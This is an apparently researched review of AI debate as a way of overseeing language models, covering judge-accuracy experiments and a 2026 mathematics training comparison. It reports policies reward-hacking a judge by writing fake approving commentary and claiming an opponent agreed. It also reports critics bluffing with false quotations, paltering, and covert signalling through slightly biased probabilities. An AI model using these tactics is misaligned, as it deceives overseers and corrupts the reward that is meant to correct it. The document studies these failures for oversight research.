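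The false persuasion was also easy to undo. Afterward, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and again ended below its starting level.

The first conversation resembles training without a critic, since one model argued and nobody replied. It shows that people who are unsure of a claim can't be relied on to notice that a fluent argument for it is false. This is a problem for rewards based on approval, but it doesn't contradict the first premise, which applies when an opponent can answer.

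The corrections include an answer, and they fit the premise. But the researchers had already told participants which model to distrust, and the misleading model had no chance to respond. In a debate, each player accuses the other of lying, and nobody tells the judge who is right. A proper test would let the misleading model reply and also let a misleading model "correct" a true argument. The human trials by Carro and colleagues, where debate improved people's verdicts, come closer because both sides argued.

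### Right verdicts and selective evidence

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In about 15% of those conversations, it didn't really try to persuade the participant. When it did try, it was still somewhat persuasive because it could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context. Liang and colleagues measured this tactic, known as paltering, and a debate that reaches the right verdict doesn't necessarily prevent it.

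Holland and colleagues describe this gap as the difference between a player's *task objective*, such as winning the debate, and a *latent objective*, which is any other goal the player pursues through the conversation. Many arguments can win the same debate, so a player can choose ones that also serve its latent objective. On the drug question, a critic might correctly point out the interaction but cite only cases that involve one company's version of drug B. The judge would reach the right verdict but might also conclude, without good reason, that other brands are safer.

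In a simple case of doubly-efficient debate, the judge accepts Alice's stated probability if it is close enough to the judge's own estimate. With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Alice can therefore bias her figures slightly up or down to convey information about an unrelated question. The information conveyed in each round grows with the square of the bias, so a small bias reveals very little. But the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the verdict stays correct.

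As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob look for errors that persist over a series of rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of signalling they studied. Their mathematical analysis measures how much the debate reveals, regardless of whether the judge notices or is misled.

The same freedom exists in the answer that a user eventually sees. If the judge would accept several true answers, the reward does not favor the least misleading one. Measuring proposer accuracy would not reveal the problem, because all of those answers count as correct.

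### From honest play to an honest model

Even if honesty is the winning strategy in debate, training still has to produce an honest model. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) describe what else this would require. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They argue that debate, combined with a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and *exploration guarantees*, would solve *outer alignment*, which means making the reward favour the behaviour that developers want.

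An exploration guarantee is an assurance that training tries enough of the strategies the theorems cover. If the critic never produces the objection that would expose a lie, training keeps rewarding the lie, however well the rules are designed.

Even a lie that the rules punish may lose too rarely for training to discourage it. In the example with a limit of 4 and three levels, a wrong answer might lose only one debate in 64, while an honest answer never loses. If the trainer ran eight debates on each answer, the wrong answer would win all eight about 88% of the time and earn the same reward as the right one. Running more debates would make the difference easier to detect, but would take more computation for each answer.

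The fourth premise is easier to believe partly because the proposer writes its answer before the critic replies, so it does the same task in training and in use. But users will ask questions that never came up in training, and the model might detect that no critic will reply. A developer could keep warning it about an opponent, as Kenton and colleagues did in training, but the model might still learn to distinguish use from training. No theorem about debate rules this out, so developers would have to check the model's answers on new questions, with and without the warning.

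## Experiments in which debaters were assigned an answer

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups tested whether lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They assigned two debaters opposite answers to a question, one true and one false, and counted how often the judge chose the true one. The first trials found no benefit from debate. Later trials found a benefit, mostly in comparison with consultancy, and in 2024 a team at New York University showed that training models to win such debates made the judge's verdicts more accurate.

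### Hiding the text to create an expert

Most of these experiments drew on *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Its hard questions are the ones most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but people with unlimited time got right. Readers judged that 81.3% of the hard questions required at least a long paragraph or two of the story to answer. The debate researchers kept only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer to each question, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

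A test of oversight needs debaters who know more than the judge and experimenters who know the correct answer. Starting in 2023, researchers met both conditions by letting the debaters read a story while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted. Like experts addressing a layperson, the debaters know the evidence and can choose which parts to mention. Fiction works well for this because the judge can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge.

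A debater could still invent a plot, so software checks each quotation against the story and marks the ones that match. The judge can trust that the marked quotations are real, but not that the debater interprets them correctly. In the drug example, the judge couldn't read the pharmacology literature but could be sure that a quoted sentence came from it.

Hiding the story from the judge only partly reproduces the gap between a layperson and an expert, because the debaters have more information but the judge can reason as well as they can. A judge who read the story could answer about as well as the debaters, whereas a layperson who read the pharmacology literature might still not understand it.

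### No benefit when judges could search the story

The earliest of these trials limited the judges' time with the story instead of hiding it from them. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other in up to 500 characters, with one to three snippets from the story as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to judge each question. They could always search the whole story, and in some conditions they also saw the snippets, either alone or with the arguments.

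About half the questions had a wrong option that met both of the team's tests for being tempting. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% when snippets were added, and 71.7% when arguments were added as well. Well-chosen evidence improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

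The writers had not responded to each other, and rebuttals might have made their arguments more helpful. The same group tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), adding counter-arguments and allowing five minutes for each judgement. Judges chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with the story and snippets, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% when they had counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was significant. A payment scheme that penalized mistakes more heavily made judges abstain more often, but the arguments still didn't help.

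Both trials tested whether arguments help people who already have good evidence and can look for the answer themselves. Such people don't much need a debater. Debate is meant for judges who can't check the answer, and the next experiment put judges in that position.

### Skilled human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judge and recruited stronger debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

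Judges competed for the best average score under this rule:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Stopping immediately with 50% on each answer scores −1. After two extra rounds, putting 80% on the correct answer scores −0.42, while putting 95% on the wrong one scores −4.42. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real uncertainty and stopping when they no longer expected another round to raise their score.

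| Who argued | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Judge accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

The difference was significant for people (p = 0.04) but not for GPT-4. Human debates were about a third shorter than human consultancies. Human debate was the only format in which the average score, −0.89, was better than the −1 a judge could get by stopping immediately.

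The gap seems to depend on how well a consultant can lie. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in human debates was that the honest debater left out useful evidence, which happened in 46% of wrong verdicts.

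Michael and colleagues infer that as debaters become more skilled, debates should become more accurate and consultancies less accurate. They base this prediction on a comparison of just two kinds of debater, GPT-4 and humans, which differ in more than skill. They also began the human debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancies until June, by which time the group of participants had changed. They ran some checks for this, but the result needed repeating because its p-value was 0.04.

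### Training Claude to debate

To test the prediction properly, researchers needed debaters whose skill they could vary. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 in self-play. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer, plus a preference-model bonus that later proved unnecessary. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers.

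On 500 questions kept out of training, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. That is well above chance, possibly because the model used clues in the wording of the answers or remembered the stories, which are in the public domain and probably appear in pretraining data. Seeing the arguments raised accuracy above the blind judge's by about 6 points at first and about 11 by the end.

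The improvement came from training the judge rather than the debaters, because each accuracy figure is an average over debaters of every strength. The debaters became more persuasive, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between their strength and the judge's accuracy. Training the judge required an answer key. The longer-term plan was to train a judge on questions with known answers, then freeze it and use it on new kinds of task, which Radhakrishnan had not yet tried.

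### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a relationship between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy. They made models more persuasive without training them, using best-of-N selection, in which another model picked the most convincing version of each argument (out of 16 in the main tests). Some debaters also revised their arguments in response to criticism. Debates lasted three rounds, and both debates and consultancies were limited to 900 words.

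| Judge | Accuracy with the question alone | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges' accuracy in debates was close to the 89% that readers with the full story achieved on QuALITY's hard questions. Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the verdicts on them were correct. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

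They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The predicted chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of debates. These ratings need no ground truth, because they depend only on which answer the judge chose. Khan and colleagues then used the ground truth to give each debater separate ratings for defending correct and wrong answers. The correct answer was easier to defend, its advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall, and judge accuracy grew with it.

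In consultancy, where the model has no opponent, selecting for persuasiveness improved the defence of wrong answers more than the defence of correct ones, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models with RLHF training already argued well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. The same pressure for approval therefore raised judge accuracy when an opponent was present and lowered it when there was none, as proponents of debate training would expect.

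The models' RLHF training may also have made debate look better than it is, by making them less willing to lie or worse at it. The result also depends on verified quotations, and a debate about the two drugs would need some equivalent, such as quotations from trusted studies.

### When the judge has the same information

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether these gains persist when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three, including QuALITY, hid an article from the judge. In the other six, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Those six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

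Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. The harder comparison was with a judge that simply answered the question itself:

| Judge | Article hidden | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
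| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

Gemma may have been too weak to learn from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the fairest tests, and they benefited little or not at all from debate. Even on the tasks with a hidden article, judges did best when they could read the article instead of a debate about it.

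Kenton and colleagues (2024) suspect that post-training trains models heavily to answer questions but very little to judge arguments, so training the judge might help. They also found a weaker link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy than Khan and colleagues had. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the judge couldn't see the article, but the pattern was less clear on other tasks. The trend may be strong on QuALITY partly because a judge who can't see the story depends on good quotations. Choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive but didn't significantly improve the verdicts, which the researchers call a mildly negative sign for debate training.

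Debate's advantage over consultancy has been more consistent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports this advantage for all five types of judge in an experiment on factual claims.

### Training debaters through self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael used QuALITY again to test whether the trend that Khan and colleagues saw with best-of-N selection would hold when debaters were trained. Before fine-tuning, their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were defending the correct answer. They fine-tuned it on judgements of 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams, which made it more accurate and better calibrated. They never trained the judge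 on transcripts from the new debaters.

The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, adapted so that it could read a whole story. It first learned by imitation from 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from debates between people and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo. Then it practised against itself:

1. The program picks one of the two sides as the target. The target writes two versions of its opening speech, and its opponent writes one.
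2. The debate continues separately from each version. In each branch, the target again writes two versions of its speech.
3. The judge reads the four complete debates and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
4. Each speech's score is the judge's average confidence across the debates that contain it.

This gives three pairs of speeches to compare, one from the first turn and two from the second. Each side was the target once for each of 1,252 questions, so one iteration produced 7,512 pairs. Arnesen and colleagues ran two iterations.

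They trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Standard DPO uses only the information that one speech was better. The variant also uses how much better it was. If two speeches, y₀ and y₁, have scores C₀ and C₁, the model should prefer the first with probability

P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)), with γ = 7 for debate

Suppose one opening speech leads to debates in which the judge is 80% and 60% confident in the target's answer, and the alternative leads to 50% both times. The scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so P is σ(1.4), or about 80%. The model's actual preference comes from how far training has changed the probability of each speech:

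P_θ = σ(β[log(π(y₀|x)/π₀(y₀|x)) − log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after imitation, x is the prompt and β is 0.5. Training moves P_θ towards P. For the two to match in this example, the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's would need to increase by a factor of about 16. A small extra term in the objective also makes the better speech more likely.

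The researchers tested the models on 433 questions held out from training. The debater's win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% after imitation to 67% after self-play, which used no ground truth. The final model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated speeches. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the probability of such a rise by chance was less than one in a million.

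The researchers trained a consultant in the same way but with no opponent. It also became more convincing. The judge sided with it 36% of the time after imitation training and 50% after the full training (52% in another passage of the paper). But the judge got no better at telling when the consultant was right.

After self-play, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. Some of what the consultants learned apparently worked only on the judge they had trained with, which is an early stage of reward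 hacking.

### Hearing both sides, or hearing a reply

A judge in a consultancy reads only one side, so any advantage for debate could come just from reading both. Arnesen and colleagues therefore added two stronger forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores the case for each answer separately, and the program averages the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches. The table gives judge accuracy across all training checkpoints. "Easier" questions are the 66% on which the debater, when trained only by imitation, chose to defend the correct answer if given a choice.

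| Format | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. The debaters' replies seem to have contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody can reply. In one two-turn debate about why a family in a story was travelling together, one copy of the model said they were missionaries and quoted a relative's plans for a growing community. The other said they wanted money and quoted the grandfather boasting about a fortune. Each then accused the other of misreading its quotation, which looks like refutation but does little to help a judge without the story decide who is right.

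The one-turn trials also separate the effect of training from that of the format. In both one-turn debate and one-turn double consultancy, the judge reads two speeches written independently, so only the models' training differs. The judge was equally accurate in both at the start of training, but was more accurate with the debate-trained models at every checkpoint in the second half, and the difference was significant at all but the last. This is the cleanest evidence from these experiments that training against an opponent changes what a model writes in a way that helps the judge.

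### From better verdicts to a more truthful policy

The model argued both sides of every question in self-play, so half of the self-play rewarded it for defending a false answer more convincingly. This made it a better advocate, but Arnesen and colleagues measured judge accuracy, not whether the model gave more true answers when asked directly. That much practice at defending falsehoods might even have made it less honest.

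Consultancy is also easier for debate to beat than RLHF would be. Consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues (2024) accept probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. A policy under RLHF chooses its own answer, and when the imitation-trained debater could do the same, it was right 66% of the time. RLHF's side-by-side comparisons are also closer to double consultancy, which debate beat by only two points.

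Michael and colleagues wanted a worst case, and a consultant told to lie shows how badly a model could mislead raters who can't check its answers. Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that this danger is real. The even split between right and wrong answers also gives the judge the same starting odds in both formats, which makes the formats easier to compare. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

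The verdicts also indicate roughly what a policy would learn if it could choose its answer. T and F are the rates at which the judge accepts true and false answers. When half the answers are true, T minus F equals twice the judge's percentage accuracy minus 100 points. The gap is therefore 54 points for debate, where accuracy was 77%, and 36 for single consultancy, where it was 68%. Either reward would favour the truth on average, debate's more strongly. On the harder questions, the gaps shrink to about 31 points for debate and 13 for single consultancy, and these averages must include some questions on which the false answer usually wins.

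After training, the consultant won more often but judge accuracy stayed the same, so T and F must have risen by similar amounts, leaving the gap between them about the same. Debate training raised accuracy by 4 points, which means the gap widened by about 8 points. These estimates assume that a policy choosing its own answers would tell the same kinds of falsehood as one assigned them, but it might instead learn to favour the falsehoods this judge finds hardest to reject.

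## The closest direct comparison: debate against AI feedback on mathematics

When a policy chooses its own answers, experimenters can directly measure its accuracy as a proposer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained the same starting model in three ways on the same kind of mathematics problems. One version learned from a judge's verdicts on its answers alone, another from verdicts given after a critic had replied (debate), and the third from the answer key. Debate led to slightly higher accuracy than training with a judge but no critic, and the accuracy lasted much longer.

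### The models and the problems

The policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, and had already had imitation training. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model. The problems came from a private dataset and resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Half the problems were for training and half for validation, and the accuracy figures below are from the validation half.

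The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues wanted this arrangement because they expect developers to use each generation of models to supervise the next. But the gap was modest, and a judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems can often check an answer by redoing the work, which a layperson judging the drug question could not do.

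The baseline policy's prompt apparently included the same warning about a hostile opponent as the debating policy's, since the paper prints only one standard set of instructions for the opening answer. The baseline judge's prompt also included a rule that the critic would win if the answer was wrong, although the baseline had no critic. If both policies did receive the warning, any difference between them came from actual critiques, and the threat of critique alone did not keep the baseline policy accurate.

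### Peak accuracy and the gap recovered

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise these results as the *performance gap recovered*, which is the share of the distance from the baseline to RLVR that debate covers:

(debate − baseline) / (RLVR − baseline) = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

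That percentage represents a small absolute gain. At its best, the debate-trained policy would solve about 21 more problems than the baseline out of 1,000 new ones. The percentage is also unstable because the denominator is small. The share would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66% if RLVR's were at the lower end of its own. RLVR had only one run, and its reward on the training problems began to fall about 40% of the way through, although validation accuracy had already levelled off by then.

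Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference, so the 2.1-point difference is three standard errors. But the calculation treats every attempt as independent, and attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the probability too high. If the effective number of attempts were a quarter of the actual number, the standard error would double and the probability would drop to about 93%.

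There were also few runs. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, while the debate runs used different limits on the critique (50, 100 and 150 words) and, in one case, different instructions. Kenton and colleagues pooled the debate runs because their accuracy curves were similar. They also found each run's peak with the same validation answers they used to report its accuracy, which overstates every method's accuracy a little. The effect may be slightly larger for debate, because a run that stays near its best accuracy has more chances to get a high score by chance.

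### What happened after the peak

The baseline's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. Its judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by MCC, the correlation between verdicts and correctness. Under debate, the reward rose less, MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

Kenton and colleagues consider this decline more important than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Such a developer could reach the baseline's 72.6% only by luck, and how much worse the results are without the critic depends on how long training continues. The paper's graphs show the decline, but its results table gives only the peaks.

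In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues add that the single policy learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. The baseline shows the same pattern as reward-model overoptimisation, except that the policy exploits a language model's verdicts instead of a reward model's scores.

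### How the unopposed policy won

The baseline policy learned to write as though its work had already been checked, adding commentary in the voice of the judge or of an opponent who could find no fault. About 90% of its answers contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone and unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

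One late example concerns a boss who puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and by lunch has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy answered 2⁷ = 128, because each of the first seven letters may or may not remain. This counts only the orders in which letter 9 comes first after lunch. The secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may deliver it when some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

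The policy gave a wrong answer and said that its logic was clear and that its opponent agreed. The judge repeated the argument with approval and described letter 9 as coming last, which contradicted the solution it was accepting. A critic could have pointed out the error in one sentence.

### What the critic changed

In the debate runs, the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but late in training it no longer showed the baseline's other habits. The judge also kept working through the mathematics. One problem was to find the values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed number. The policy correctly gave 64 and ¼. The critic claimed the solution contradicted itself over the case where the first term is zero. The judge checked that case, found it produced no further answers, and ruled for the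 proposer.

The critic usefully pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also used emphatic formatting and exaggerated certainty to sway the judge. When its limit was raised to 150 words, it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debates, although the proposer's accuracy held up. Accuracy collapsed when there was no word limit.

Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training to produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the rules restrict it. They found their word limit by trial and error, and it worked for these models and this judge. Without an answer key, a developer would find it harder to tell whether a limit was tight enough, because a critic lowers the proposer's reward whether it wins by bluffing or by finding real errors.

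### Slower learning as another explanation

The debating policy also moved away from its starting point more slowly than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the opening answer. The debating policy may have been stable partly because it had not yet moved far enough to find the judge's weaknesses.

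The paper reports no baseline trained at the lower rate, so it does not rule this out. Two points count against slower learning as a full explanation. It should delay the peak, but it would not obviously raise it. Also, matches between earlier and later players suggest that proposers stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, so accuracy stayed level for a long period while the baseline's kept falling. A baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of updates to its answers would test this explanation more directly.

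Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, and each step also involved generating critiques, so it used more computation than the baseline. The comparison did not adjust for this difference. More training would not have helped the baseline, whose accuracy was already falling, but a developer could spend the extra computation on a stronger judge or on letting the judge reason for longer. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether that would help as much as a critic.

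### A weaker judge, with and without a rebuttal

They did test a worse judge, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem on its own. The baseline policy exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. Validation accuracy followed the same order.

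In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal made no difference because the judge was already performing well. With the weakened judge, a rebuttal brought accuracy nearly back to that of ordinary debate under the standard judge. MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate, which led Kenton and colleagues to suggest that the rate of decline matters more than the starting level. This fits Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which even a small advantage for true answers is enough for slow progress.

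The transcripts are less reassuring than the curves. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including false reports of what the proposer had written. The proposer's rebuttals used emphatic language and accusations. In one exchange, the proposer's solution was correct, and the critic identified no error but told the judge to examine the calculus closely. The proposer restated the derivation, and the judge accepted the answer in a few sentences. The rebuttal helped by countering a vague attack, but it added no new mathematics.

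Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from rebuttals in debates between untrained models. An untrained critic has had no practice at fooling the judge, so a rebuttal may have little to correct.

### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the proposer to give a wrong final answer and disguise it as a correct one. Early in training, the policy tried to comply, often clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest whole number n such that n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root all differ when rounded down. The policy's working ruled out every case it tried, but it still answered 1,024. The judge at one point claimed to recognise 1,024 as the known answer, but then recalculated, found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and rejected the solution.

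With further training, the policy stopped following its instructions and solved the problems correctly. Peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary runs, with and without a critic, and debate again protected the judge better. Kenton and colleagues think that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake.

In another run with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. The proposer's peak accuracy was still roughly the same as in debates without misleading instructions. The dishonest critic made the verdicts worse, but true answers evidently still earned more reward on average than false ones.

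This is reassuring evidence that the incentive is strong, but Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt. A model that had acquired its own goal in earlier training might keep that goal, or might answer correctly only when the judge was evaluating its answers.

### Convincing a judge carries over more easily than mathematics

The gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much larger for RLVR than for either method that used a judge. To investigate, Kenton and colleagues repeated the baseline and RLVR with a fifth of the training data. With RLVR, the policy learned the training problems faster but did worse on new ones, as expected from overfitting. The baseline also became less accurate on new problems, but the judge's scores for its answers fell much less.

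Their tentative explanation is that mathematical skills are specific to certain kinds of problem, while a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems. A solution to one geometry problem may not help with the next, but a confident tone that persuades the judge on one will probably work on the other. They warn that a small number of exploitable questions could therefore have a disproportionate effect on the policy's behaviour. If the same is true of factual questions, a policy that learned to give confident but unfounded answers about obscure drugs might also start giving them on subjects where it could answer correctly.

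### Simpler remedies that failed

Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic did worse than the baseline. One had the judge pick the better of two solutions to the same problem, with a reward of 1 for the chosen solution and 0 for the other. The policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, although Kenton and colleagues had hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognize a wrong one beside it.

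This result matters here because RLHF usually uses the same kind of comparison. A comparison must produce a winner even when both solutions are right or both are wrong. If each solution had an independent 70% chance of being right, this would happen in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. In practice the share is higher, because both solutions attempt the same problem, whether easy or hard. In those pairs, the reward depends on something other than whether the final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues concluded that comparisons train a policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, including preferences unrelated to correctness.

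The evidence is preliminary. The run had no separate validation problems, although its baseline used the same data and nearly the same number of judgements. It gives some reason to doubt that the side-by-side format protects RLHF, but it had no human raters or reward model, so it doesn't measure how quickly RLHF itself would go wrong.

The other attempt made the policy write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format diverted effort from the mathematics.

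Some versions of debate also failed. Preliminary runs that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. Other groups have reported conflicting results on whether the critic must be trained.

### A critic trained with the answer key

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main experiment, which could mean that the critic had reached the limit of its ability to spot errors. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the ground truth. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so it was capable of spotting errors.

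In the other version, the critic earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too erratic to give a clear signal or too reluctant to change its initial view. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. The two versions set different tasks, so their rewards are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that the critic had less trouble recognising errors than getting a weaker judge to act on them. In the drug example, a critic might know about the interaction and still fail to persuade the judge.

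The judge ruled only on the final answer, which may have made this harder. If a critic exposes a faulty step, the answer might still be right by accident, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself to be sure. That removes part of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only needs to settle one small dispute.

### How far the baseline is from RLHF

The single-player baseline differs from RLHF in more than its use of a language model as the judge:

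| | RLHF as usually practised | The single-player baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the verdict | Human raters | A frozen language model |
| What the verdict is | Which of two answers is better | Whether one final answer is correct |
| Where the policy's reward comes from | A reward model fitted to the verdicts | The verdicts themselves |
| What the questions are | Requests of many kinds, often with no answer key | Competition mathematics |

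Human raters would probably resist some of the tricks that worked on Flash Lite. Most people would notice, for example, a solution that contains its own favourable review. But raters have other weaknesses, and Wen and colleagues found that training made their models better at getting wrong answers accepted. Under RLHF, the policy can also exploit the reward model's errors without any person seeing the answers. The baseline's decline shows that a policy can get worse when it trains against a fixed and fallible judge, but it doesn't show how soon or how far an RLHF policy would decline.

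The critic's benefit could also be larger or smaller with human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human verdicts, but results varied widely when language models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with the same debaters, though that drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068). One model's response to critiques is therefore a poor guide to another's, and an even poorer guide to a person's. None of the judges' verdicts was used as a reward, so the trial also doesn't show how accurate people's verdicts would remain if a policy were learning to exploit them.

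Producing correct mathematics also differs from making truthful assertions. Kenton and colleagues did not test the policy for misconceptions, sycophancy or calibration, and they expect language-model judges to be much worse at telling sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments in fields without an objective check.

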